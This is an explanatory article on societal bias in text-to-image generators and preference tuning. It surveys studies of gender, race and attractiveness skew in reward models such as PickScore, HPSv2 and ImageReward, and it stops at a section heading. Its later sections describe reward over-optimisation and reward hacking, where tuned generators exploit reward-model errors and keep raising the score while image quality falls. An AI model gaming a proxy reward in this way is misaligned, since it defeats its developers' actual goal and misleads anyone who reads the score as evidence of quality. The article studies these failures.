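# Reducing societal bias in text-to-image models with human-preference tuning, and the risk of reward over-optimisation

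## Image generators, societal bias and tuning on human preferences

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written description, called a prompt. Anyone can download Stable Diffusion or FLUX, while OpenAI's GPT Image, Google's Nano Banana and Midjourney run as commercial services. Developers first train such a model on a very large collection of captioned images. Many then tune it using a reward model, which scores an image and its prompt. The score is meant to predict whether people would choose that image over another. This tuning makes the images more pleasing to users and closer to the prompt.

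Tuning on human preferences also affects societal bias, meaning a systematic skew or stereotype in who appears in the images for a given prompt and how they are shown. If images of some groups of people score higher than images of others, tuning will tend to make the generator produce more images of those groups. Researchers have also used the same method to reduce bias, by rewarding demographic balance. In both cases, the score is a proxy for something that nobody can measure directly, and a generator can score highly without achieving it.

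### From noise to an image

Most of the models at issue are diffusion models. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) explains that training corrupts real data on purpose and generation undoes the corruption. Training starts from a real image, x_0, and adds a little random noise at each of T steps until only noise, x_T, remains. A neural network learns to predict the noise at each step so that it can be removed. To make a new picture, the sampler starts from fresh noise and uses the network to remove some of it repeatedly, typically over a few dozen steps. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers, which the network uses at every step to steer the noise removal towards a matching image. Stable Diffusion runs this process on a compressed version of the image and expands it to pixels at the end,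 which saves a great deal of computation.

Flow models, which are closely related, instead learn a velocity, dx/dt = v(x, t), that gives the direction in which to move any half-formed image x at time t. The sampler follows these directions from noise to a finished image. Liu, He and Li (2026) point out in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* that this path is deterministic, so all the variety among images for one prompt comes from the starting noise.

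In both cases, a prompt c gives a probability distribution over images x, written π(x | c). A neutral prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" names a person or role without stating gender, race or age. The image still has to depict these traits in some way, and the share of women among the model's doctors is the share of starting noises that lead to an image of a woman.

That share also depends on a setting that users can change. At each step most samplers run the network twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerate the difference:

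guided prediction = empty + w × (prompted − empty)

Raising the guidance scale w makes images follow the prompt more closely but vary less. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, generated faces for 33 occupations with FLUX.2 at five scales. On average, an occupation's highest and lowest shares of women across the five scales differed by 15.9 percentage points. A measurement of a generator's bias therefore applies to the model at a particular setting.

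### Harm in one image, skew over many

Some societal bias is visible in a single image, such as a caricature of an ethnic group or a demeaning picture of one produced by a prompt about poverty. Other bias appears only across many images. In *PopAlign*, Li, Singh and Grover (2024) prompted SDXL, a Stable Diffusion model from 2023, for 100 images of a "doctor" and got six women. For "engineer" they got none in 100. No single image is wrong, since a doctor may well be a man, but each batch is badly skewed. Preference tuning can miss this skew because raters and reward models normally judge images one at a time or in pairs. They can mark down a demeaning image, but they can't take into account that 94 of the 100 doctors were men. Li and colleagues therefore collected preferences over sets of images.

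The two forms are harder to separate in practice. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model, which takes images and text together, to rate individual images from 0 to 5 for how far they show a known stereotype. One of their neutral prompts describes a woman in a wedding dress beside a groom, and all four models they tested produced a white couple. Each picture is harmless on its own, and the default becomes visible only when it recurs across pictures. Over 1,831 such scenes, GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49 and Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.16. Dai and colleagues deliberately selected hard cases, keeping only scenes where the neutral prompt had already leaned towards the stereotype on another generator, Alibaba's Qwen-Image. Their finding that 52% of Qwen-Image's pictures from neutral prompts show the stereotype is therefore not an estimate of a general rate.

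Their more useful result is that Qwen-Image often fails to follow prompts that contradict its default stereotype. In scenes where all three pictures made from neutral prompts showed the stereotype, requests for the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time and requests for its opposite 54%. Qwen-Image produced a man for "a mover helping with relocation", and still produced a man in every sample when the prompt said "a woman mover". Users therefore cannot rely on prompts to override a strong default, which is part of the case for changing the model.

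### Measurements of newer models

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) found that the skew towards men did not shrink steadily across four successive Stable Diffusion models. They generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations, and men made up 77.0% of the images from version 1.5, 77.3% from version 2.1, 81.0% from SDXL and 70.1% from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Women hold 48% of US science jobs, but across the four models they made up between 1% and 18% of the scientists. The rise at SDXL may be an artefact, because Gupta and Brown ran every model at 512 by 512 pixels and Stability AI built SDXL for 1,024. The newest of the four models dates from 2024. Gupta and Brown also tested OpenAI's GPT-image-1, but with only 20 images for each of five occupations, too few to do more than suggest a smaller skew (68.5% men, against 84.5% for the open models on the same occupations).

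The direction of gender skew varies between commercial models. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) generated 3,200 images in January 2026 from prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". Gemini 2.5 Flash Image produced women 93.7% of the time, while GPT Image 1.5 produced men 70.6% of the time, so a correction that always adds women would make Gemini's skew worse. A classifier labelled 95.9% of the Gemini faces and 96.9% of the GPT faces as white. Small changes in wording had large effects. GPT Image 1.5 produced men 99.2% of the time for "a human being" but 27.5% of the time for "someone".

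Men also dominate images of occupations. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports men in 73.9% of 134 Midjourney images covering 67 occupations. In *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026) took 25 prompts from the topics of university software courses, made ten images per prompt with each of two models, and labelled the results by hand. GPT Image 2 showed a man in all 64 of its images of one person programming alone, while 52% of the people it showed programming together were men.

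The sample is small, but the contrast may reflect how the pictures are judged. A rater or automatic check that looks at one picture at a time can see and reward a mixed team, but cannot detect that 64 pictures in a row each show a lone man. Entezami and colleagues did not test this explanation, and other causes are possible, including instructions that a commercial service adds to the prompt.

Counting how often each group appears also misses differences in how its members look. Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, scored the attractiveness of faces from 27 generators, using prompts that specified race and occupation but not looks. On their main automated measure, White faces outscored Black faces by 0.23 among photographs of real people and by 0.61 among generated faces, so bias in the measure cannot explain the whole gap.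 They name preference tuning as one possible cause, but successive releases change training data, tuning, filtering and architecture together, and an outside audit cannot separate their effects.

### Two measures of balance

To compare models, researchers reduce the shares of each group to one number. Suppose an attribute classifier, a model that labels the perceived gender, race or age of a depicted person, sorts the images into D groups, and p_d is the share in group d. Normalised entropy is

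H = −Σ p_d log p_d / log D

and runs from 0, when every image falls in one group, to 1, when all groups are equally common. The Fairness Score, which Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, take from an earlier method, FairImagen, has the same range:

F = 1 − Σ|p_d − 1/D| / (2(1 − 1/D))

If five groups have shares of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first is 0.4 above the equal share of 0.2 and each of the others is 0.1 below it, so the gaps sum to 0.8. The denominator is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, which gives F = 1 − 0.8/1.6 = 0.5. To reach balance, 40% of the images would have to change group, which is half of the worst possible case, 80%. Normalised entropy for the same shares is 0.76, so scores on the two measures are not directly comparable.

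F and entropy can also rank two models differently. Shares of 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0 again give F = 0.5 even though two groups no longer appear, but entropy falls to 0.66. Entropy is more sensitive to the loss of a small group.

Both numbers depend on choices about how to measure bias. Onoda and colleagues pool the shares over all their prompts before computing F, so a model that made every doctor a man and every nurse a woman would score a perfect 1 for gender, given equal numbers of doctors and nurses. F also depends on which automatic evaluator labels the images. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, on 200 occupation prompts and five perceived-race groups, their three evaluators gave F values of 0.29, 0.42 and 0.49. Finally, the formula uses equal shares as the target distribution (the mix of groups to aim for), a choice that needs justification.

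### From human choices to a tuned model

Preference tuning begins with comparisons. Raters see two or more images for the same prompt and pick the one they like better, or put them in order. A reward model r(x, c) then learns to give the winner, x_w, a higher score than the loser, x_l. The usual recipe is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(x_w beats x_l) = σ(r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

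Two images with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an image that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c)) over all the comparisons. This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, and it is large when the reward model scores the rejected image well above the chosen one. If raters chose pictures of one group over otherwise similar pictures of another 55% of the time, the best-fitting scores would differ by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

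Next the generator changes so as to earn a higher reward, under a restraint. With π_ref for the original model and π_θ for the tuned one, the objective is to maximise

E[r(x, c)] − β × KL(π_θ(x | c) ‖ π_ref(x | c))

The first term is the expected reward of the tuned model's images, and the second is the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over the tuned model's images. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. A larger weight β penalises the tuned model more heavily for differing from the reference model.

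This objective has an exact solution, which Li and colleagues state in an equivalent form:

π*(x | c) = π_ref(x | c) × exp(r(x, c)/β) / Z(c)

Here Z(c) only makes the probabilities add up to one. If the scores have the same distribution for images of men and women, tuning leaves each group's share unchanged, so a reward free of demographic preference does not correct an existing skew. An SDXL model that produced six women in 100 images of doctors would still produce six. If the scores differ by group, a smaller β shifts the shares further, even with the same reward model. In a model that starts with equal shares and has the score gap of 0.2 from the example above, the favoured group rises to 55% of images with β = 1, which matches the raters' mild lean. With β = 0.1 it rises to about 88%, and with β = 0.05 to about 98%.

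### Ways to optimise

No one can compute the exact solution for a real image generator, so several types of method approximate it or increase the reward in other ways.

Reinforcement learning treats each denoising step as an action and gives a reward only for the finished image. DDPO, an early method of this kind, generates images, scores them, and makes the steps that led to high scores more probable. DDPO needs only the score, so the reward can come from anything, including a human or a counting rule. The training signal is noisy, however, because the model has to learn about dozens of steps from one score at the end.

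Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) steadies that signal by comparing images made from the same prompt. The model generates a group of images for each prompt, and each image's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation: A_i = (r_i − mean) / std. Training then makes images above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Flow models follow deterministic sampling paths, which leave nothing to explore, so Flow-GRPO adds random noise during sampling. Liu and colleagues report that it raised accuracy on GenEval, a test of how well images follow their prompts, from 63% to 95%, which suggests how strongly these methods can optimise a reward. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a trivial difference in score can drive a full-sized update if the images' scores are otherwise equal. For example, rewards of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80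 and 0.81 produce exactly the same advantages as rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1.

When the reward model is a neural network, the training code can compute the gradient of its score, which shows how each part of the image would have to change to raise that score. It can then pass the gradient back through the denoising steps to update the generator's weights. ReFL does this through a single late step, and DRaFT through the whole chain or its last few steps. Both learn faster than reinforcement learning, but training can also exploit any quirk in the reward model directly through the same gradients.

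Direct preference optimisation, DPO, skips the separate reward model. It rearranges the exact solution so that the generator's own probabilities play the part of the score, and trains on the chosen and rejected images by maximising

log σ(β log[π_θ(x_w | c)/π_ref(x_w | c)] − β log[π_θ(x_l | c)/π_ref(x_l | c)])

A diffusion model cannot readily compute the probability of a finished image, so Diffusion-DPO uses a bound calculated over the denoising steps instead. In effect, it trains the model to improve on the original at removing noise from the images raters chose, relative to the ones they rejected. Any bias in the raters' choices remains in these preference pairs.

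Optimising the starting noise does not change the model's weights. The method generates an image, computes how the score would change with the noise, adjusts the noise, and repeats the process. Each image requires many runs of the model, and the improvement applies only to that image.

Best-of-n selection is even simpler. It generates n images and keeps the one with the highest score. Even this changes who appears in the output. In an extreme case, a reward model might always score male doctors above female ones. If 6% of the doctors a generator produced were women, the best of four images would show a woman only when all four did, about once in 77,000 batches. If the reward model always scored female doctors higher instead, the selected image would show a woman in 22% of batches.

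### The reward as a proxy

Lamba and colleagues describe reward modelling as the construction of a proxy, a measurable score that developers optimise in place of the goal it stands for. The goal might be images that serve the people who ask for them and do no wrong to the people they depict. Several substitutions separate the score from that goal. Raters' quick choices between a few images stand in for lasting satisfaction, and the raters stand in for everyone else. The reward model then predicts what the raters would have chosen. Its predictions are least reliable on images unlike those the raters saw, and optimisation tends to produce such images. Because the model scores each image separately, the score does not measure skew across many images.

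A reward can still be over-optimised if a fairness measure replaces the preference score. A reward for balance depends on a classifier's labels, and a generator can score well by producing exaggerated features or faces that fit the classifier's categories and little else.

Reward over-optimisation means optimising a proxy past the point where the real goal stops improving or gets worse. It commonly takes the form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the reward to score highly without doing what its developers wanted.

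## Where demographic preferences enter the data and the reward model

A reward model may score images of one demographic group higher than images of another because of the people who chose between images, the images they were shown, or the network the model was built on. Three widely used reward models, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward, all began as networks trained on captioned images. PickScore and HPSv2 started from CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a piece of text, and ImageReward started from a similar network called BLIP. Their developers then trained PickScore on human comparisons from the Pick-a-Pic dataset, HPSv2 on comparisons from the Human Preference Dataset (HPD), and ImageReward on comparisons from ImageRewardDB.

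### Instructions to annotators

The Pick-a-Pic dataset records choices people made on a website, where they typed their own prompts and then picked one of two images or declared a tie. The instruction was "Click the image you personally prefer" (quoted in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026). *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), the dataset's own paper, reports over 500,000 examples from 35,000 prompts, and *FestDPO* (2026) reports 851,293 pairs in a second version. The dataset keeps anonymous user identifiers, which *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) used to fit separate rewards to 631 of the most active users. Nobody told the visitors what makes an image good, so a click may reflect the quality of the picture, its subject or the looks of the person in it.

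*BalancedDPO* (2025) reports that HPDv2, the second version of HPD, holds 798,090 choices on 433,760 pairs of images. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bias at the End of the Score* that HPDv2's makers took prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of real users' prompts, and used a language model to improve them and remove bias. Annotators then ranked groups of images from ten generators, with instructions to consider "personal aesthetic appeal" as well as image quality and match to the text. Cleaning the prompts does not address bias in the annotators' choices.

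ImageRewardDB is smaller and much more tightly controlled. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired annotators through a professional company and rejected applicants whose test answers agreed too little with the researchers' own. Annotators rated each image from 1 to 7 for overall satisfaction, match to the text and fidelity, and ticked boxes for problems such as distorted bodies or violence. They then ranked the four to nine images for each prompt, and the software blocked any ranking that contradicted their ratings. The dataset contains 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts, and 3,360 of those prompts were mainly about people.

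The annotation guide for ImageRewardDB addressed prejudice with a box for images that show a protected class "in a demeaning way, or as superior/inferior to others". For most tasks, it also ranked fidelity and harmlessness above match to the text. Annotators found no images that fit the box's description, so the box can't have affected the rankings much. The guide also made beauty part of the fidelity score, describing an image with the top score as free of errors, "beautiful and coordinated". An annotator who followed the guide closely could still have given an image a higher score for a handsome face.

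These papers quote no instruction telling annotators to disregard the race, gender, age or looks of the people shown. The choices were also noisy, with pairs of ImageRewardDB annotators agreeing on about 65% of comparisons. The ImageReward model predicts about 65% of the choices in its test set. When two pictures are close in quality, a small preference about the person depicted may decide the ranking.

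### Attractive faces in a user study

Mannering and colleagues tested whether people mistake an attractive face for a better image. They recruited 51 participants online and kept 47. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Half of the versions of the instructions asked for a ranking by "image fidelity/quality" and half by "aesthetic preference". Participants then rated every face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

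The main test used only the two real photographs in each set, so generation errors cannot explain why a participant ranked one above the other. For each participant, the researchers averaged the difference in attractiveness between the higher-ranked and the lower-ranked photograph. These averages tended to be above zero under both the fidelity wording (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetic wording (p = 0.0006), and were larger under the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028). Asking about fidelity rather than aesthetics therefore weakened the preference for attractive faces but did not remove it. Familiar faces did not rank significantly higher, which makes it less likely that participants were simply favouring celebrities they recognised.

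Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so they may have called a face attractive to be consistent with having ranked it first. Ratings from a separate group would remove that problem. The comparison of wordings is the less certain of the two findings because it rests on 47 people split between two instructions.

To see what such choices could do to a leaderboard, Mannering and colleagues replayed them as matches under the Elo system, which came from chess and which public image leaderboards such as LMArena use to rank models. With a lead of d points, a player should win this share of matches:

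expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

One team consisted of less attractive real photographs (average rating 34.1) and the other of more attractive generated faces (67.9). Over 10,000 simulations, the generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning 67% of matches. In the reverse pairing, the more attractive real photographs (63.5 against 53.7) led by only about 12 points.

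The attractiveness gap was 34 points in one pairing and 10 in the other, so the two pairings are not symmetric. Both teams were hand-picked to differ in looks. The simulation shows that attractiveness can outweigh the difference between a real photograph and a generated one, but it does not estimate the error in any existing leaderboard. Many prompts on real leaderboards do not produce a face.

A preference for attractive faces favors some demographic groups over others if attractiveness scores differ by group, as they did between White and Black faces in Alvero and colleagues' measurements.

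### Gender and ethnicity in the recorded choices

The study by Mannering and colleagues used new participants, so it cannot establish what the original annotators did. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) examined the datasets directly in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, a study of video generators, which developers often tune with image reward models. They searched HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic for pictures of people doing any of 42 activities, such as baking or fishing, and used three vision-language models to label the people's perceived gender and ethnicity. This left 28,783 comparisons from HPDv2 and 14,958 from Pick-a-Pic.

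In comparisons between a picture of a man and a picture of a woman, HPDv2 annotators chose the man more often for 18 of the 26 activities with suitable pairs, and Pick-a-Pic users chose the woman more often for 11 of 18. Cai and colleagues interpret these results as opposite gender preferences, but the counts are weak evidence. If each activity were a fair coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about 48% of the time. Counting activities also ignores how many comparisons each one had and how strong the preference was. HPDv2 may well lean towards men, but chance alone would often produce the Pick-a-Pic result.

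Cai and colleagues report a strong preference for images of White people, but they do not report what share of all the images showed each ethnic group. White people accounted for 43.3% of preferences in HPDv2 and 40.1% in Pick-a-Pic, more than any other group. If 43.3% of all the images in HPDv2 showed White people, annotators who ignored ethnicity would have produced the same figure.

### Editing one attribute at a time

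Reward models are easier to audit than people because researchers can give them thousands of nearly identical images. Mannering and colleagues edited 100 CelebA-HQ portraits with a diffusion autoencoder, a model that can strengthen or weaken one feature of an existing image. They edited each of 40 facial attributes separately, at four random strengths, which produced 16,000 images. They then scored every image against the caption "a photo of a face" and correlated the scores with the strength of each edit.

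| Reward model | Correlation with "attractive" | Other strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | chubby −0.58, oval face 0.49 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | young 0.56, oval face 0.55 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | oval face 0.47, chubby −0.45 |
| MPS | 0.49 | pointy nose 0.49, chubby −0.46 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | narrow eyes −0.39, wearing necklace −0.34 |

"Attractive" had the strongest correlation of the 40 attributes for every model trained on human preferences, including MPS, except ImageReward, where it came fourth. It was not in the top five for two scorers without such training, CLIP and LAION-Aesthetics, which predicts aesthetic ratings.

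PickScore is CLIP with further training on Pick-a-Pic. Adding lipstick lowered the CLIP score (−0.31) but raised the PickScore (0.51). The correlation had the opposite sign before the preference training, so it cannot come from the pretrained network. The likely source is Pick-a-Pic, whether through its users' choices or the images they chose between.

ImageReward's weaker correlation with attractiveness is consistent with its annotator instructions, which put less weight on taste than those for the other datasets. But the wording may not be the cause, because ImageReward also differs in its annotators, images and underlying network. When a language model wrote a specific caption for each image, the correlation tended to fall for the other models and disappeared for ImageReward. Vague prompts such as "a photo of a face" let looks affect the score more.

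Edits of this kind may change other features too. Making a face more "attractive", for example, could also make it younger, sharper or more heavily made up. Mannering and colleagues therefore repeated the test on unedited photographs, using only HPSv3 because the other models had trained almost entirely on generated images. The correlation between attractiveness and score was 0.35 on both CelebA-HQ and SCUT-FBP5500, a set of faces that people had rated for beauty, so attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores on each dataset. The correlation is much weaker than in the edited images, but editing artefacts cannot explain it.

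### Scores by gender and ethnicity

To measure the effect of gender directly, Cai and colleagues used FLUX to make 100 images for each combination of activity, ethnicity and gender. They scored the images against prompts that left gender out, such as "An East Asian person is baking cookies". They then converted the scores to a common scale in standard deviations and subtracted the women's average from the men's, so a positive number means that images of men scored higher.

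The average gap was −0.07 for CLIP, −0.12 for PickScore, −0.10 for HPSv2.1 and +0.60 for HPSv2.0, where negative values indicate a lean towards women. Only HPSv2.0 differed significantly from CLIP on average. PickScore's slight lean towards women was already present in CLIP, so the preferences of Pick-a-Pic's users are not needed to explain it. PickScore's gap also differed between groups, at −0.35 among Latino people and +0.15 among Indian people.

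HPSv2.0 strongly favours images of men, while HPSv2.1, from the same developers, slightly favours images of women. HPSv2.0 was trained on HPDv2, where the recorded choices also lean towards men. The developers have not released the data for HPSv2.1, so outsiders cannot find out what changed.

To isolate the effect of the choices, Cai and colleagues also trained two reward models on the same pairs of images, always labelling the man as the winner for one model and the woman for the other. The gender scores were +1.53 and −0.74, respectively. Labels alone can therefore produce a large gap in either direction, although real annotators are never so consistent.

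For ethnicity, each model's scores were converted into shares for seven groups, so equal treatment would give each group 14.3%. The differences from that figure were small, ranging under HPSv2.0 from 4.2 percentage points below it for White people to 3.2 points above it for Middle Eastern people. HPSv2.1 gave the highest share to Latino people, and PickScore gave it to East Asian people. HPSv2.0 gave White people the lowest share even though they made up 43% of preferences in its training dataset. This is easier to explain if the 43% reflects how common White people were in the images than if it reflects a strong preference among annotators.

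### Matched images and occupational stereotypes

Abdel Magid and colleagues reached a different result on ethnicity. They used three collections of "counterfactual" images, sets of pictures meant to differ only in the person's race or gender. CausalFace consists of synthetic faces, while SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS show people at work or in other settings. They scored the images with PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, CLIP and VQAScore. VQAScore, which uses no preference data, is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture shows the text.

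The prompts named either an occupation or a trait, as in "a photo of a dishonest person". For each reward model, collection and prompt, they fitted a linear regression:

score ≈ β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender)

β₂ is the gap between women's and men's scores, and β₃ is the difference in that gap between races. If a reward model measured only image quality and fit to the prompt, and the images really were matched, all three coefficients would be close to zero.

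The reward models scored images of men and women differently, and occupations produced the largest gaps. Of the 30 prompts with the biggest gender differences, an average of 27.4 named an occupation. The models tended to score women higher for jobs that US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show are held mostly by women, and men higher for jobs held mostly by men. The gaps were smaller in SocialCounterfactuals, where uniforms and surroundings also indicate the job. In that collection, the prompts with the largest differences included words such as "thug", "terrorist" and "exotic" as well as occupations.

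The reward models scored men higher in many jobs that employment figures show are held mostly by women, but they did not score women higher in jobs held mostly by men. Something besides how common men are in each job must be raising their scores.

To compare racial groups, Abdel Magid and colleagues ranked the images within each matched set by score and averaged the ranks. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, with White men above White women. The order stayed the same for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". CLIP generally ranked Black people last. VQAScore ranked White people above Black people for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones. Ranks don't show the size of a gap, so a tiny but consistent difference looks the same as a large one.

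The result for HPS conflicts with Cai and colleagues' finding that HPSv2.0 gave White people the lowest share. The images and prompts differed: one team scored matched portraits and scenes against traits and occupations, and the other scored FLUX images of everyday activities. The versions may have differed too, as Abdel Magid and colleagues write only "HPS", and the two versions that Cai and colleagues tested differed greatly on gender. Until someone runs both tests on one version, it is safer to read its ranking of racial groups as dependent on the images and the prompt. ImageReward's low ranking of Asian people may be related to its strong negative correlation with narrow eyes in the editing audit, but neither team tested that.

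### The limits of matched images

No pair of images differs only in race or gender. Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that their matched sets also vary in earrings, facial hair and background, and that a true counterfactual for race is not well defined. Some of these differences, such as a changed background, are avoidable flaws. Others, such as a beard, are part of how viewers perceive gender, so removing them all would leave no gender difference to test.

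Image quality is harder to rule out. A generator trained mostly on White faces may draw other faces less well, with odd skin texture or poor lighting. A reward model that gave those images lower scores because of the flaws would be working as intended, but the result would appear in the audit as racial bias. Because Cai and colleagues named the ethnicity in the prompt and let FLUX draw the whole scene, clothing and setting could also have changed.

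Changing the prompt while keeping the pictures the same solves part of the problem. Write D(c) for the gap between a woman's picture and a man's picture under prompt c:

D(c) = r(x_woman, c) − r(x_man, c)

If the woman's picture is sharper and sharpness adds the same amount to every score, subtracting D(handyman) from D(nurse) removes that effect and leaves the reward model's link between gender and job. The CausalFace results allow this comparison because Abdel Magid and colleagues scored the same faces against many occupations. Their evidence of occupational stereotyping is therefore stronger than the imperfect matching suggests, as is the evidence from VQAScore's reversal between praise and criticism.

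The HPS and ImageReward rankings lack this protection because they put images of white people first whatever the prompt. That result is consistent with a fixed racial preference, but also with a consistent difference in image quality. The order was the same across several image sets, so a single faulty set is an unlikely explanation, but the generators behind those sets could share a weakness.

Researchers auditing a reward model need to separate race from lighting, clothes and hair if they want to claim that race itself causes a lower score. They don't need to do this to predict the effect of tuning, because tuning responds to the score regardless of its cause.

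### Error or correct prediction

Abdel Magid and colleagues treat higher scores for typical images as a failure to measure quality. One could answer that developers trained the reward models to predict which image people choose. If people comparing images for the prompt "a nurse" choose pictures of women more often, a model that predicts their choices accurately will score those pictures higher.

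The instructions to annotators help settle which view is right for a given dataset. A Pick-a-Pic user who chose a picture because the person in it was young and good-looking followed the website's instructions. A higher PickScore for such pictures may then be a correct prediction, and the mistake is treating the score as a measure of quality. ImageRewardDB's annotators, however, were told to judge match to the prompt, fidelity and harm, so a higher score for White people in equally good pictures would be an error by the dataset's own standard, even if it predicted the annotators' choices perfectly.

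The defence is weaker still for scores that are supposed to measure only how well an image matches its text. If women hold 90% of nursing jobs and make up half of all adults, a randomly chosen woman is nine times as likely to be a nurse as a randomly chosen man. Gender is therefore evidence of occupation in a portrait with no other clues, which may be why the gaps shrank once uniforms and workplaces were visible. But that evidence is relevant only to guessing someone's job. A picture of a male nurse fully matches a request for a picture of a nurse, so giving it a lower score because of his gender is an error.

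Even if such scores were accurate, they could still do harm, because tuning can amplify a slight bias. It is also unclear whose preferences an accurate score would represent. ImageRewardDB's annotators read the prompts in machine-translated Chinese and had instructions to look up unfamiliar Western references. Pick-a-Pic's choices came from whoever visited its website.

It is still unknown whether the scores are accurate in this sense. Mannering and colleagues found the same preference for attractive faces in people and in reward models, but on different tests. For race and gender, none of the three audits made the direct check, which would be to have people choose between the matched images and compare their choices with the Bradley-Terry probabilities that the scores imply. If people chose the male nurse half the time and the scores implied 40%, the reward model would have added a bias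 that its raters did not have.

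## What goes wrong when a generator is optimised too far against a score

After enough tuning, a generator's images no longer resemble those the raters saw. Their scores are then not backed by human choices about similar images, so a rising score is no longer evidence that the images are better.

### Why optimisation selects for errors

For a fixed prompt, suppose that the score of an image x is

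r(x) = v(x) + e(x)

where v(x) is how highly raters would value the image and e(x) is the reward model's error. Training responds only to the sum. An image can score highly because people would like it or because the reward model overrates it, so a method that favours high scores also favours overrated images. If v and e are independent, normally distributed and equally spread out, then on average half of any gain from picking high-scoring images is error. The other half is real, so the images still improve, although by less than the score suggests.

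Quality falls when the errors grow as the generator moves away from the reward model's training images. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, give this as a main cause of reward hacking, and they use the exact solution of the penalised objective to show how much an error can matter. For two images of the same prompt,

π*(x_1) / π*(x_2) = [π_ref(x_1) / π_ref(x_2)] × exp((r(x_1) − r(x_2)) / β)

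Suppose the original model produces a distorted image and an undistorted one equally often, and the reward model wrongly scores the distorted one 0.1 higher. Tuning with β = 0.05 makes the distorted image about seven times as common as the undistorted one, and lowering β to 0.01 makes it about 22,000 times as common.

Methods that pass the reward model's gradient back into the generator can find such errors especially quickly. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) compares the result to an adversarial attack, in which changes too small for a person to notice make a classifier mislabel a picture.

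### The curve of over-optimisation

In a typical training run, the score and the real quality of the images rise together at first. Quality then levels off and declines while the score keeps rising. In their survey of GRPO methods, Liu and colleagues describe late-stage images as having artefacts, over-saturated colours and a monotonous style. Because asking people to judge every checkpoint is expensive, researchers usually track quality with held-out measures, which are not used in training.

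He et al. tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write legible text inside images, using a text-recognition program as the reward. After 600 steps without a KL penalty, text accuracy had risen from 0.58 to 0.93, but HPSv3, a held-out preference score, had fallen from 9.70 to 8.11, and PickScore from 22.40 to 21.82. The model also got worse at following prompts about objects, with GenEval accuracy falling from 0.63 to 0.52. The example images contain the requested words but are noisy, with blurred backgrounds.

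This run meets a strict definition of reward hacking that He and colleagues adopt from earlier work. A reward is hackable if some generator that maximises it does worse on the true goal than the original model did. A generator can be over-optimised without meeting that definition if its performance on the true goal has fallen from its peak but is still better than the original model's.

Held-out scores are also proxies, and they can miss a decline. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tuned FLUX on HPSv2.1 with Flow-GRPO. The HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.310 to 0.367, while GenEval accuracy dropped from 0.663 to 0.517. ImageReward, which was not used in training, rose slightly from 1.670 to 1.703, so anyone relying on it as the independent check would have concluded that the images had improved.

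### How far reward models agreed with people in 2024

*Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024), an early study of the problem in image generation, measured the errors directly. Kim, Jeong and colleagues built a benchmark called TIA2 from 550 prompts, most of them about numbers of objects ("three deer") or pairs of objects. They made 50 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 2.1, and three annotators judged whether each of the 27,500 images matched its text. At least two of the three approved about 42% of the images.

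The researchers then calculated how often each reward model scored a matching image above a non-matching one for the same prompt. Random guessing would score 0.5. On a varied set of prompts, ImageReward scored 0.76, PickScore 0.75 and CLIP 0.67. On counting prompts, ImageReward scored 0.66, PickScore 0.73 and CLIP 0.60. ImageReward therefore ranked the wrong image higher in about a third of the counting comparisons, leaving many errors that optimisation could exploit.

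A scorer's errors can show up even without training the generator. Kim and colleagues used BLIP-2, a network without preference training, to pick the best image from pools of 16, 64 and 256. The chosen images got worse as the pool grew. A larger pool is more likely to contain at least one image that the scorer badly overrates.

### Which rewards produce which faults

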